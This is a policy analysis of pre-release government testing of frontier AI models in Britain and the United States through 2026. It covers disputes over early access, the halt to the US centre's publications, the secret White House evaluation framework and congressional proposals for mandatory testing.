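Politico reported in April 2024 that the British institute was not getting the early access that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the year before. Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before release, but other leading developers had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

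A month later, the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by these reports and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Both companies' replies had some merit. In early 2024 there was no established way to hand over an unreleased model securely, and sharing one with every interested country would multiply the risk of theft. But companies had accepted praise for agreeing at Bletchley Park to early testing before they had worked out how to do it. By the end of 2024 British testers had examined new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so at least part of the problem was practical.

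The next dispute was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025. Google published a short safety report about three weeks later and a longer one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked for a firm timetable for future safety reports.

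Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the British institute and other outside testers. It did not say whether the institute tested Gemini 2.5 before the public could use it. Google had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March release "experimental".

The parliamentarians had a stronger case on openness than on access. At Seoul, companies promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models, with exceptions for sensitive information, but they did not promise to give the British institute every model. Google's use of "experimental" shows how a company can narrow a promise through its choice of words. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

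Early access can also be too short to be useful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Automation helps with benchmarks, but an outside team still needs time to learn how a new model fails.

### Releases in the summer of 2026

Anthropic provided the closest case in 2026 to a model release before the government was satisfied. In the second week of June, the company released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Within days, the government imposed export controls on its two most advanced models. The order was to cut off foreign access, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, but the effect was wider. Sy and Hudgins wrote in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the company was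 forced to disable its new model altogether.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. It's unclear whether the US centre had tested these versions before their release, or what it found if it had. Anthropic may have skipped a test, or the centre may have tested the models and another part of the government reached a different view. The public record is consistent with either explanation, though they would be very different failures.

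OpenAI and Google cooperated more visibly that summer. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release that the government had requested. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Neither company is known to have released a model over the government's objection. But an untested release that drew no objection would be hard to detect, so the absence of known violations is only weak evidence that companies submitted every important model.

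### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. The stated worry was that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report.

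The centre could continue testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the security agencies' new role and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because outside researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

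Despite the pause, the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted foreign models or relaxed the order. The order changed little for American models, because the centre had not published an assessment of a named one since December 2024.

The centre then seems to have stopped publishing. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports had ended, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by ABC News. On 8 November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. On 24 November NIST published the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The centre is publishing on methods again, but the draft does not assess any particular model.

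### A framework only the participants can read

The executive order classified the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework for how companies and the government are to work together. Outside observers had therefore expected to see the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

When the administration finished the framework in August, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This remark states the administration's decision but gives no reason for it. Rozen noted that the official gave no details at the time of how the government would report test results.

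Allied governments were also uncertain about the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access to models. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. A month later, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. If the framework had been public, the institute could at least have known whether to expect such a request.

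The framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it. By then the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon produced 132 pages but redacted almost everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

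The two sides in a lawsuit agreed in September on producing records. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is more serious than the original decision not to publish, because the administration had already made an agreement on records.

### Who runs the US centre

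The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then dropped him. SAN reports that officials pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being brought on board, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

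Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall resigned in July after three months. The department said then that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the centre still had none, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters relayed the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The officials were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly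 invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

In November, an AP investigation cited two anonymous former government officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre would benefit from both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A tester that reports directly to the White House may also get a quicker response to a dangerous result than one that reports through a standards agency.

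Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. There is still a real risk of interference, because Cairncross reportedly helped order the centre to stop publishing, and his office later refused to release the framework documents. If the same office also supervises the testers and their findings stay private, outsiders cannot detect interference. Publishing the findings would be the simplest protection. AP compared the situation with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests and publish the data.

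The agencies leading the new White House scheme also have staffing problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had also lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The NSA has far more expertise in hacking but is the agency least used to explaining itself in public.

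### Should the rules be secret?

Administration officials defend secrecy mainly on security grounds. Publishing a set of hacking tests would show foreign governments which abilities the United States considers most dangerous, and companies could train their models to do well on the questions. A developer that knew the threshold could aim to stay just below it.

Companies also have reasons to want confidentiality. They are more likely to admit a flaw or submit an unfinished model if the details will not reach competitors or the press. In the letter, Budd accepts much of this but still wants more openness.

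A coalition of 28 organisations sent Trump a letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

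Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations went further, calling the decision "baffling" and objecting to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, called terms known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by the leaks, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

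The security argument is convincing for the test questions, fairly good for the threshold and weak for the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or how a company can dispute a decision. The argument about candour doesn't justify secret rules either, because it concerns what companies tell the government. Tax authorities, for instance, publish their rules and keep individual returns private.

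### Smaller and open-weight developers

The coalition also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could shape the market in their favour and help them capture their regulator. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Outsiders can't compare the draft with the final text, so they can't tell whether the companies' comments changed it.

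Accounts differ on how closed the process was. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present, but Forlini's sources said various smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of open models, also attended. The process therefore extended somewhat beyond three companies, but developers without an invitation still could not read the rules.

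This matters most for a small company building a closed model. Suppose it has $60 million and spends $6 million a month. A 30-day review that delays its first product uses a tenth of its money, while a large company can keep selling its older models. If the small company knew the threshold, it could plan for the delay or build a model that didn't need a review. Because the threshold is secret, it has to ask the government, and the answer may come after it has spent most of its budget on training.

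Open-weight developers worry instead that the framework's reported exemption for their models will push customers towards closed models that the government has reviewed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exempt models as the cheaper alternatives.

So far, price seems to matter more to many customers than government review. SAN reports that Chinese models' share of weekly American use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had stayed above 30 percent since February 2026, up from an average of 11 percent a year earlier. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all businesses, but there is little sign in these figures that the lack of a government review is driving customers away from open-weight models.

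The administration has also considered restricting Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued in July that such restrictions would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". He was objecting to import policy rather than the testing framework, but he raised the same worry that security rules can protect large companies from cheaper competitors.

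Public rules would still leave start-ups at some disadvantage. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) compares compulsory audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it tries to enter the frontier market. Whether these requirements keep new companies out depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and tests, but start-ups could at least argue about both if the rules were public.

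### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Critics on the left and right had already called the White House scheme a de facto licensing system. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June, it said such arrangements for government access should not become the "long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis company RANE. RANE thought such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

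Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the pattern a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposes regulation but intervenes case by case without clear rules. This description fits the events of June better than "licensing" does. A licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these protections when they had to delay or withdraw products, as they might under a licensing law.

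In the administration's defense, it intervened over models with exceptional hacking ability, both companies got their products back on the market, and the executive order rules out compulsory permits. Two cases in one month also don't establish a permanent system. But a company planning its next release has to allow for a third intervention. It can't tell from the order how likely that is, and it isn't free to treat a Commerce Department request as merely advice.

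### Proposals to make testing mandatory

By the summer of 2026, some of the companies were asking for compulsory tests. On 2 June, OpenAI proposed that the US centre should evaluate frontier models before release. Under its proposal, the centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. On 12 June, the government restricted Anthropic's models, although no such system was in place.

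Khan points out that OpenAI's version would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. If the centre had two teams and each evaluation took a team 30 days, it could complete about 24 evaluations a year. If companies released 36 covered models in that time, a third would reach the public without a finished test, without any company breaking the law. A power to block releases would prevent this, but companies would then have to wait for their models to be tested.

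She also warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the government still has no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. If Congress overrode the state laws before those methods existed, developers might face no working rules for several years. Under OpenAI's proposal, the centre would develop the methods with the companies it evaluates, which is quick but gives those companies a good deal of influence. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself more quickly and independently than a new industry of private auditors could.

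Congress has considered both weak and strong versions. The table shows the main proposals in the order they appeared.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Main provisions | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan), June 2026 | Discussion draft | A federal framework for AI | Would override them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and others), July 2026, later revised | Bill in the House, H.R. 9925 | A new regulator, an evaluation system and power to block dangerous models | Would leave stronger ones in place |
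| Senate negotiators' plan, September 2026 | Under negotiation in September | A duty to take reasonable steps against harm, and power to block unsafe models | Would override them |
| Senator Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Statement of principles | A federal role in testing | – |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy), December 2026 | Discussion draft | The same broad structure as the FRONTIER Act | Would leave stronger ones in place |
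| MONITOR Act (Schiff), December 2026 | Bill in the Senate | The same broad structure as the FRONTIER Act, with approval required before release | Would leave stronger ones in place |

A safety group criticized the June draft as doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care". Under the plan, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The plan also included the power to block models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

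The FRONTIER Act appeared in July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her principles in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

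In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge that the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in the first week of December were the revised FRONTIER Act and the two newest proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, while the MONITOR Act goes furthest, with a full licensing system that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

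A regulator in the Commerce Department would be civilian but not necessarily independent. The US centre already belongs to that department, yet its reports stopped and its staff ended up answering to the White House. A law could protect a regulator better by requiring it to publish its findings, fixing its director's term and guaranteeing its budget.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Until Congress passes one, American companies can legally refuse a federal test before release, and the administration can keep the results to itself.
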